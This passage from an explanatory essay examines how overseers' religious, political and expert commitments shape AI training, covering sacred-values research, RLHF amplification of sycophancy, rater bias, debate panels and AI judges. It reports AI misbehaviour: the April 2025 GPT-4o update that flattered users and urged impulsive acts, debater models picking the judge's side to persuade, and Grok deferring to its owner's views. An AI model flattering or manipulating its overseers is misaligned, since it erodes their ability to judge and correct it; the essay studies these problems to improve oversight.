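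The money reduced anger and support for violent opposition among participants who weren't absolutists, but increased both among absolutists. The settlers showed the same pattern, including when the offer was a life free of war and terrorism instead of money, so dislike of a bribe probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

Symbolic concessions made absolutists less hostile, roughly halving the odds of intense anger among the students and cutting the odds of intense support for violence among the settlers by three quarters. Participants didn't think deals with these concessions were more likely to bring peace, so they don't seem to have been responding to a practical benefit.

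The deals were imaginary, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for an effect in the predicted direction to count as significant. But the University of Michigan's *Religion a potent force for cooperation, conflict, research shows* reports that a 2010 study found the same reaction to material offers among Iranians who regarded their country's nuclear programme as a sacred right. They opposed giving it up more violently when the deal included economic aid or an easing of sanctions.

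Earlier laboratory studies, mostly with American undergraduates, had suggested that sacred values are more flexible. People reacted angrily when asked to exchange a sacred value for money, but could accept exchanging it for another sacred value. Some researchers concluded that such values are only "pseudosacred" and that people will give them up if offered enough. The issues were central to the lives of the people Ginges and colleagues studied, which may be why the absolutists among them didn't compromise.

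Paying people can reduce partisan answers to factual questions, but these results suggest that offering the religious overseer money to reconsider a doctrine might make her defend it more fiercely. Atran, Axelrod and Davis, in *Sacred Barriers to Conflict Resolution*, suggest that resolving disputes over sacred values may require concessions that acknowledge the other side's core concerns. Similarly, the overseer might consider an AI debater's argument more fairly if the debater began by acknowledging what the doctrine protects. The peace-deal experiments did not test this. They measured hostility to a compromise, not whether anyone changed a moral belief.

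### When a commitment is a safeguard

Resistance to persuasion isn't always a fault. The commenter who told Dai that gut feeling is a check on theories that call for mass killing also called reflection "divergent and unsafe". On this view, a conviction that argument can't change might stop someone from acting on bad reasoning.

The commenter was talking about instincts, but a religious or moral commitment could have the same effect. The essay on fanaticism gives some support for this. Someone who firmly believes that nobody may kill or torture innocent people has a commitment about means, which fanatics lack. Removing all firm commitments from overseers would remove this one too.

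A little evidence suggests that commitment makes people harder to sway. *Sacred values in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict* found that Palestinians who regarded the central issues of the conflict as sacred were less open to social influence. This makes peace harder to negotiate, but it might also be harder for colleagues or a persuasive AI system to lead such an overseer astray. Among the COVID-19 judges, sceptics were also more likely than mainstream judges to keep a correct answer when a consultant argued against it.

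Dai's reply about instincts also applies to commitments, which may give bad answers about artificial minds or people 80,000 years away. A commitment can also demand an atrocity, and holding it firmly then protects nobody. The most loyal Nazis, for example, were hard to talk out of their beliefs.

### One overseer and two arguments

Suppose an overseer called Ruth belongs to a church that teaches that nobody may deliberately take an innocent life, that only human beings can be wronged because only they have souls, and that doubting either teaching is a sin.

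During an epidemic, the system Ruth is training argues that the government should kill the 2,000 infected people in a remote town to save 200,000 others. The system is honestly trying to help, but it has badly overestimated how fast the disease spreads. Ruth can't find the mistake, but she rejects the plan because her church forbids it. A more open-minded overseer might have approved it.

A year later, the government wants to run simulations containing millions of artificial minds. Suppose these minds can suffer, and the system gives good reasons for thinking so. Ruth can't find a mistake in this argument either. She rejects it because she believes the minds have no souls, and she teaches the system that their pain doesn't matter.

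If the system tries to serve an idealised Ruth, the result depends on how she reflects. If she reflects within her church, she will probably keep all three teachings and give the same two answers. If she spends years with philosophers who disagree with her, she may give up the teaching about souls and decide to protect the simulated minds. But she may also give up the absolute rule against killing, and then accept the next argument for destroying a town. The designers could try to arrange a process that changes one belief and keeps the other, but they would have to decide for themselves which belief is right, and idealisation was supposed to make that unnecessary.

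Whether Ruth's stubbornness does more good than harm also depends on the arguments she is likely to hear. Suppose she accepts 10% of both sound and unsound arguments for changing her moral views. An open-minded colleague accepts 80% of the sound ones and 40% of the unsound ones. The table shows what happens if each hears 100 arguments.

| Arguments heard | Ruth accepts | Her colleague accepts |
|---|---|---|
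| 10 sound, 90 unsound | 1 sound, 9 unsound | 8 sound, 36 unsound |
| 90 sound, 10 unsound | 9 sound, 1 unsound | 72 sound, 4 unsound |

The numbers are invented, but they show why Christiano and Dai might want different overseers. If most of the arguments come from honest systems that reason well about morality, Ruth misses many good arguments and her colleague makes few mistakes. If most come from manipulators, or from honest systems that are poor at philosophy, her colleague accepts 36 bad arguments and Ruth accepts nine. Accepting just one of those could destroy a town, but if the system had been right about the epidemic, Ruth's refusal would have led to 200,000 deaths.

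The designers may be able to get some of what they want without changing Ruth's mind. They could ask her to teach the system to postpone irreversible decisions and to tell the government when other people disagree with her. She could also agree to pause the simulations while someone else studies them, since her church forbids doubt but would allow her to wait. In the epidemic, postponing irreversible decisions would have given the government time to check how fast the disease was spreading.

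## Whether choosing, combining or replacing overseers changes the result

Instead of working around Ruth, the designers could hire someone else, put her on a panel, or give her job to an AI judge. But changing the overseer helps only if an overseer's leanings affect the trained system. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from training on human preferences, where a reward model learns to predict raters' choices.

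### How a slight preference for agreement can grow

Raters seem to reward agreement. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed ratings that Anthropic had collected. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), they found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs, and that training a system to satisfy such preferences sometimes made it less truthful. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) cites 2024 research in which human evaluators gave more weight than advanced AI judges did to whether an answer supported their views, and were less sensitive to its errors.

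Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose two answers are equally good, and raters choose the one that agrees with them 55% of the time. The reward model learns to give agreement a small bonus. A common form of training then raises the system's reward while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the standard formula for this, with β as the strength of the penalty,

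new odds of agreeing = old odds × (0.55 / 0.45)^(1/β).

If β is 0.1, a system that used to agree half the time will agree about 88% of the time. These numbers are invented, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the same process, in which biased comparisons produce a biased reward, and training on that reward produces a system more biased than either. It also cautions that earlier evidence attributing sycophancy to raters is mostly observational and doesn't cleanly separate the possible causes. Its remedy keeps the same raters and changes the training to prevent the system from becoming more agreeable than it was before.

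OpenAI ran into this problem when it released an updated GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It doesn't claim that the ratings alone would have caused the problem.

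Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial was unlikely to expose the fault, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. But some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

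### Raters' politics and nationality

Most people prefer agreement. Differences between groups of raters can also affect a system, although the measured effects are smaller. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI answers to questions involving gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. For emotional awareness, conservatives scored the answers about 27% higher than liberals did, and Black participants scored them 44% higher than White participants did.

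The researchers then trained seven fairly small models on the ratings of one group at a time. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about five percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 points less toxic than those trained on men's. The effects were narrow. For example, training on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness didn't significantly change how toxic a model was.

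This is fairly direct evidence that a group's leanings carry over into the system. It doesn't show which group's model was better, because the AI model GPT-4o-mini did the scoring. If its scoring of emotional awareness was closer to the liberals' views, their models would have scored higher for that reason alone. People within each group also disagreed a good deal, so knowing a rater's politics would do little to help developers predict how that person would rate a particular answer. Ali and colleagues didn't compare raters by religion, so their results aren't direct evidence about an overseer like Ruth.

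*PLURAL* (2026) used answers from a representative survey of 92 countries to generate about 500,000 artificial examples of what people in 20 of those countries would prefer. Training on one country's examples moved models towards that country's values, with errors up to 27.7% smaller than those of strong alternative methods. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the resulting answers more representative of their national values. The experiment shows that models can learn national values from preferences. It is weaker evidence that ordinary raters pass on such values without anyone intending it, because the researchers designed the examples to carry them.

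Models do not pick up every leaning their overseers have. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) trained two models on examples that shared a single preference, and the models moved significantly towards it for nearly 40% of the preferences tested. A preference for concise answers cut the length of the models' answers by 60%. Preferences about style may be easier to learn than a doctrine about souls, which affects few questions, and in less obvious ways.

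The same person may also rate differently at different times. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that working conditions shift raters' judgements and that the shift carries over into the trained system. If a whole team works under the same conditions, its members' errors could be correlated even if the members have nothing else in common. Developers who looked only at the team's politics and nationalities would miss this correlation.

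### When the system follows its owner

A system can also take on the views of someone who never rated an answer. In July 2025, days after Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, the programmer Simon Willison reported in *Grok* (2025) that he had asked the model which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Before answering, it searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes similar reports about abortion and immigration, and notes that Grok had no official instruction to follow Musk.

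xAI gave an explanation, which Willison quoted a few days later. When someone asked Grok what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions. Since it knew that xAI had made it, it looked for what the company or Musk had said. xAI responded by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The new wording told Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

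If this explanation is right, the cause was Grok's idea of whom it should represent, and a more balanced set of raters might not have changed that. The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) mentions Musk's efforts to make Grok a challenger to what he considers "woke" orthodoxy. An owner who wants a particular outlook can also influence a system less visibly, by choosing raters who share it, writing their instructions, or discarding the ratings that don't fit.

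Researchers can separate the two kinds of influence by changing one and holding the other fixed. Ali and colleagues changed the raters and kept the training method the same, so the differences between their models came from the ratings. xAI changed an instruction without collecting new ratings. If that stopped the searches, as the company says, then they didn't depend on raters' preferences that only retraining could remove.

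Economists call the people on whose behalf an agent acts its principals, and an AI system can have several. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) distinguishes the developers and companies behind a system from the people it affects. A system can perform well and be transparent but still serve one group at another's expense. Hiring representative raters therefore gives the public only as much influence as the system's owner allows the ratings to have.

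### Written principles

Developers can also write down what they want instead of inferring it from ratings. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, an AI model compares answers according to written principles, and its judgments replace some of the human comparisons. This should make the training signal depend less on who the raters are. Ali and colleagues object that the method bypasses human disagreement by fixing the principles in advance, and that small groups of developers often choose such norms.

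OpenAI has a document of this kind, the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI says it rewards agreement with the Model Spec, along with correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, but it doesn't say how much weight each has. The account describes practice in 2025, so it doesn't show how far OpenAI or its competitors relied on written principles and AI feedback in 2026.

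OpenAI's sycophantic update shows that a written principle can fail to have its intended effect. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the update came out, but OpenAI didn't test for it before release. Someone has to turn the principle into rewards and tests, and decide what to do when those conflict with a more popular answer.

Written principles move human judgement to an earlier stage. A prejudice in the principles affects every comparison that depends on them, while one rater's prejudice affects only that rater's comparisons. Principles also need interpretation. If one principle is to respect religious belief, an AI judge must decide whether giving the religious overseer the geologists' date for the rock is disrespectful. But outsiders can read the principles and object to a particular sentence, which is much harder to do with half a million ratings. Developers could also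 share the writing by asking people from different backgrounds to discuss a series of cases, having an AI system draft principles from their answers, and letting the participants correct the draft.

### Panels that vote and panels that talk

The best evidence on panels comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by María Victoria Carro and colleagues. In their study, 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar subjects such as nuclear fusion and mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each claim over three short rounds.

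Debate moved 20.7% of the people who judged alone from a wrong answer to a right one, and only 4.3% from a right answer to a wrong one. Consultancy didn't improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The researchers also tried several ways of combining people's judgements:

| Who decided | Accuracy before debate | After debate | After discussion |
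|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote of three, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| People who then talked to each other | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| People who then talked to two AI judges | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The gains from debate were significant for single judges and for both kinds of voting. Discussion made no significant difference to accuracy in either group, but participants ended up more confident than they had been before the debate (71 compared with 56). The discussions lasted only three to ten minutes, so longer ones might have had more effect.

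Weighted voting had the highest accuracy, but most of its gain came from the debate. The researchers formed the 72 groups of three afterwards, from people who had read the same debate and answered separately, so no panel actually voted. Across the pool, 61.3% of individual answers were correct after debate, so the weighted vote was only about four points more accurate than the average person in the pool.

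A panel's starting beliefs made a much larger difference. In half of the groups, most members started with the true general belief about the subject, and debate raised the accuracy of the weighted vote from 72.2% to 86.1%. In the other half, most started with the false belief, and debate raised accuracy from 19.4% to 44.4%. A developer who happened to recruit the second kind of panel would therefore still get the wrong answer more often than the right one after debate.

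Weighting votes by confidence worked because confident people were more likely to be right. Those who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time. But the researchers chose topics on which people have weak prior beliefs. Ruth would be very confident that artificial minds have no souls, so this method would give her the most influence on the question where her colleagues would want her to have less.

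### Correct minorities that give way

The same study tested panels of AI judges. It instructed each judge to start with either the true or the false general belief, and gave one side a majority of one. Some panels consisted entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while others combined different AI models with different demographic personas.

In panels of three copies, judges in the minority changed their answers during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. Minority judges who were right changed their answers more often (25.8%) than those who were wrong (17.7%), even though they had been more confident. When the researchers required the panel to agree, minority judges changed their answers 53.8% of the time, and discussion lowered the panels' accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

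In diverse panels of seven, a judge in the minority gave way more often when wrong (27.8% of the time) than when correct (11.1%). In panels of seven identical judges, the pattern was reversed (8.6% when wrong and 16.5% when correct). Panels of three showed the same tendency, but the effect of diversity was significant only in panels of seven. Discussion raised the accuracy of the diverse panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. Adding more copies of the same judge had no reliable benefit.

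The judges on the diverse panels had different personas and also came from different models. Some of those models probably knew more about the subjects, and they were more accurate from the start. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from diversity itself. It does suggest that organisers should record each judge's verdict before any discussion, so that they can see when judges in the minority switch to the majority's verdict. This would be easy with human judges too, although the study's short human discussions showed no comparable harm.

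### Why voting removes some errors and keeps others

As in the tree of 27 subquestions, voting corrects mistakes that judges make independently and keeps those that most of them share. By that standard, the three overseers in the repository case look like a good panel, because each misjudges a different subject. On each subject, the other two could outvote the one who is wrong: the religious overseer on the fault, the party member on the water, and the engineer on the canisters. The panel would add 75,000 years to 20,000 and correctly reject the site, which none of them would have done alone for the right reasons.

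But overseers with different commitments can make the same error if they want the same answer. The party member and the engineer would both welcome a verdict that the site is safe. He has good reason to accept her figure of 150,000 years for the canisters, and she might accept his 250,000 for the water, since her earlier report supported the site. They would then outvote the religious overseer, who is right on both points, and the total would come to 400,000 years.

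A developer choosing a panel should therefore consider which outcome each person's interests favor. A political party, a company and a profession might all want a project to go ahead, and a panel with one member from each would then be less diverse than it looked. Adding someone from a party that opposed the project would help more, though that person might be biased in the other direction.

### When there is no correct answer to find

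The panel also has to decide how much exposure is acceptable for the people who will live near the site. Suppose its members agree on all the facts but propose limits of 1, 3 and 10 units. The average is about 4.7, which nobody proposed, and the median is 3, which only one member wants. Either might be a fair compromise, though a different panel would give a different number. But there is no reason to think that combining the proposals has cancelled out errors, because the members may not have made any.

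A panel can still show how wide a moral disagreement is, separate it from disagreements about facts, and find options that everyone can tolerate. The system could then tell the government that reasonable people proposed limits between 1 and 10, and show which of those limits the site would meet. If it learned only the majority's choice, it might present one side of a moral dispute as settled.

Ali and colleagues found a practical reason to keep disagreements in the training data. Their raters differed on about 85% of the answers, and training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes. Averaging the ratings worked nearly as well as keeping them all, so the larger number of training examples can't fully explain the improvement. Training only on answers that raters agreed about worked worst, but this could be only because there were few such answers. Less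 toxic answers also aren't necessarily fairer to the minority.

Even a very diverse panel of raters can express its range of values only if the answers it compares reflect different values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that the preferences of 15,000 people from five countries varied substantially more than the responses of 21 leading AI models. The researchers therefore changed how they generated candidate answers before collecting 233,319 comparisons.

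Debate has a particular weakness on moral questions and matters of opinion, because debaters may choose the side that suits the judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested four AI models on 145 such questions. They told each model that the judge's outlook conflicted with the position the model usually took, then let it choose which side to argue. The models tended to choose the judge's side. If both debaters can choose their sides, a panel may never hear the case against its own values. Developers could assign the sides, as most debate experiments do, and keep the judges' backgrounds from the debaters.

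The same study found that models were more persuasive when they argued for the position they usually took. On questions with no correct answer, a debate could therefore spread the debaters' leanings to the panel. But the judge in that experiment was another AI model, so the effect on people is uncertain.

### Replacing people with AI judges

An AI judge doesn't get tired, has no community to answer to, and can give millions of verdicts. It can also be more accurate than human judges. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 study, Claude Sonnet 4 without an assigned belief was right 85.3% of the time before the debates and 78.9% afterwards. The drop was not statistically significant, and the model still did much better than the people. Its training data had probably included many of the facts, an advantage it would not have on a question nobody had answered.

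Debate itself helped these AI judges much less reliably than it helped people. It significantly raised GPT-5.2's accuracy, from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers chose judges weaker than the debaters. Stronger judges might do better, but in scalable oversight the judge will usually be weaker than the system it judges.

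AI judges also have leanings. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) tested 20 models on questions about converting between religions, using 14 religious categories. Every model favoured some religions over others, even when the researchers reworded or repeated the questions. Different models favoured different religions, which suggests that developers' later training contributes to the pattern. A company that chooses a model to judge answers about faith therefore also chooses a set of religious preferences, probably unintentionally.

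*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) found that most models also rarely bring religion into answers about everyday ethical problems, including some where people strongly expected it. They mention it more often when the subject is grief or happiness. Miller's complaint about secular overseers could therefore apply to AI judges too. If the woman who wants to give her savings to a monastery asks for help, an AI judge might reward an answer that treats her faith as irrelevant. A panel of judges from several companies might not correct this, since most of the models share the habit.

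Carro and colleagues (2025) also found stable moral priorities in models. When obeying the law conflicted with keeping a promise, the models always put the law first. That priority is defensible, but an AI judge that has it will pass it on as consistently as a committed person would, and across far more verdicts.

Developers may not be able to correct these leanings by telling an AI judge to answer as a member of a particular group would. Rahman and colleagues' personas did not make AI judges agree with the people they imitated, and *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that adding more demographic details can make the match worse. A young conservative Catholic nurse won't necessarily hold the views that surveys find in each of those groups.

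Someone must still choose the AI judge, write its instructions and check its verdicts. Ali and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini against human experts, who agreed with it 85% of the time. Disagreements scattered at random would make the scores a little noisy, but if they all concerned answers that conservatives liked, the comparison between groups would be unreliable, and the overall rate of agreement wouldn't show it. Developers can test a judge on factual questions with known answers, but on questions of value they can only compare its verdicts with those of people they choose.

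### Expertise, representativeness or open-mindedness

The case for choosing experts is clearest on questions of fact. A corrosion expert is more likely than a random member of the public to notice that the canisters will fail early. Experts may also notice faults that most users like, as OpenAI's testers did. The objection is that experts have reputations to protect and often learned from the same teachers and textbooks. This objection applies to the engineer in the repository case, who is an expert. The government could look for experts who took no part in the earlier report and work for competing institutions. In a small field it may not find many, and they may still share the field's assumptions. On moral questions, people don't even agree on who the experts are.

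Choosing a representative group of overseers gives more of the people a system affects some say in how it behaves. It also makes it harder for a developer to mistake its own staff's outlook for common sense. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* presents representative sampling as one of its main contributions and points out that a single overall score can hide disagreements between groups. But a representative group will share the public's misconceptions. If most people wrongly believe a technology doesn't exist, most panels will start out believing that too.

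Small panels also represent people badly. If a minority makes up 20% of the population, a random panel of three will include none of its members about half the time. A larger sample only partly solves this, because someone still has to decide which population to represent. The first version of that study's framework covers the United States and the United Kingdom. Most religious believers live elsewhere, and the people who will live near the repository in 80,000 years can't take part. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* similarly acknowledges that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users from every culture.

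Choosing open-minded overseers seems to address value commitments most directly. The designers could prefer people who change their minds when the evidence changes, and who judge the same borehole readings the same way whichever site they come from. But an open-minded person may also accept a persuasive mistake, as Ruth's colleague did more often than Ruth. The designers want someone who accepts most sound arguments and very few unsound ones.

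People who select overseers can measure how well candidates judge arguments only if they already know which arguments are sound. That is possible for arguments about arithmetic or borehole data. For arguments about souls or future generations, they would have to rely on their own opinions, and might select people who are easily persuaded to agree with them.

These criteria suit different parts of the same problem. In the repository case, the government could ask independent corrosion experts to judge the canisters before they talk to one another. It could ask a large and varied group of citizens what exposure they would accept, and keep the full range of answers. It could use the test with the swapped site labels to screen whoever combines the results. Each group would still need enough authority to affect the decision. OpenAI's expert testers, for example, noticed that something was wrong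 with GPT-4o, but the company gave more weight to the users who liked it.
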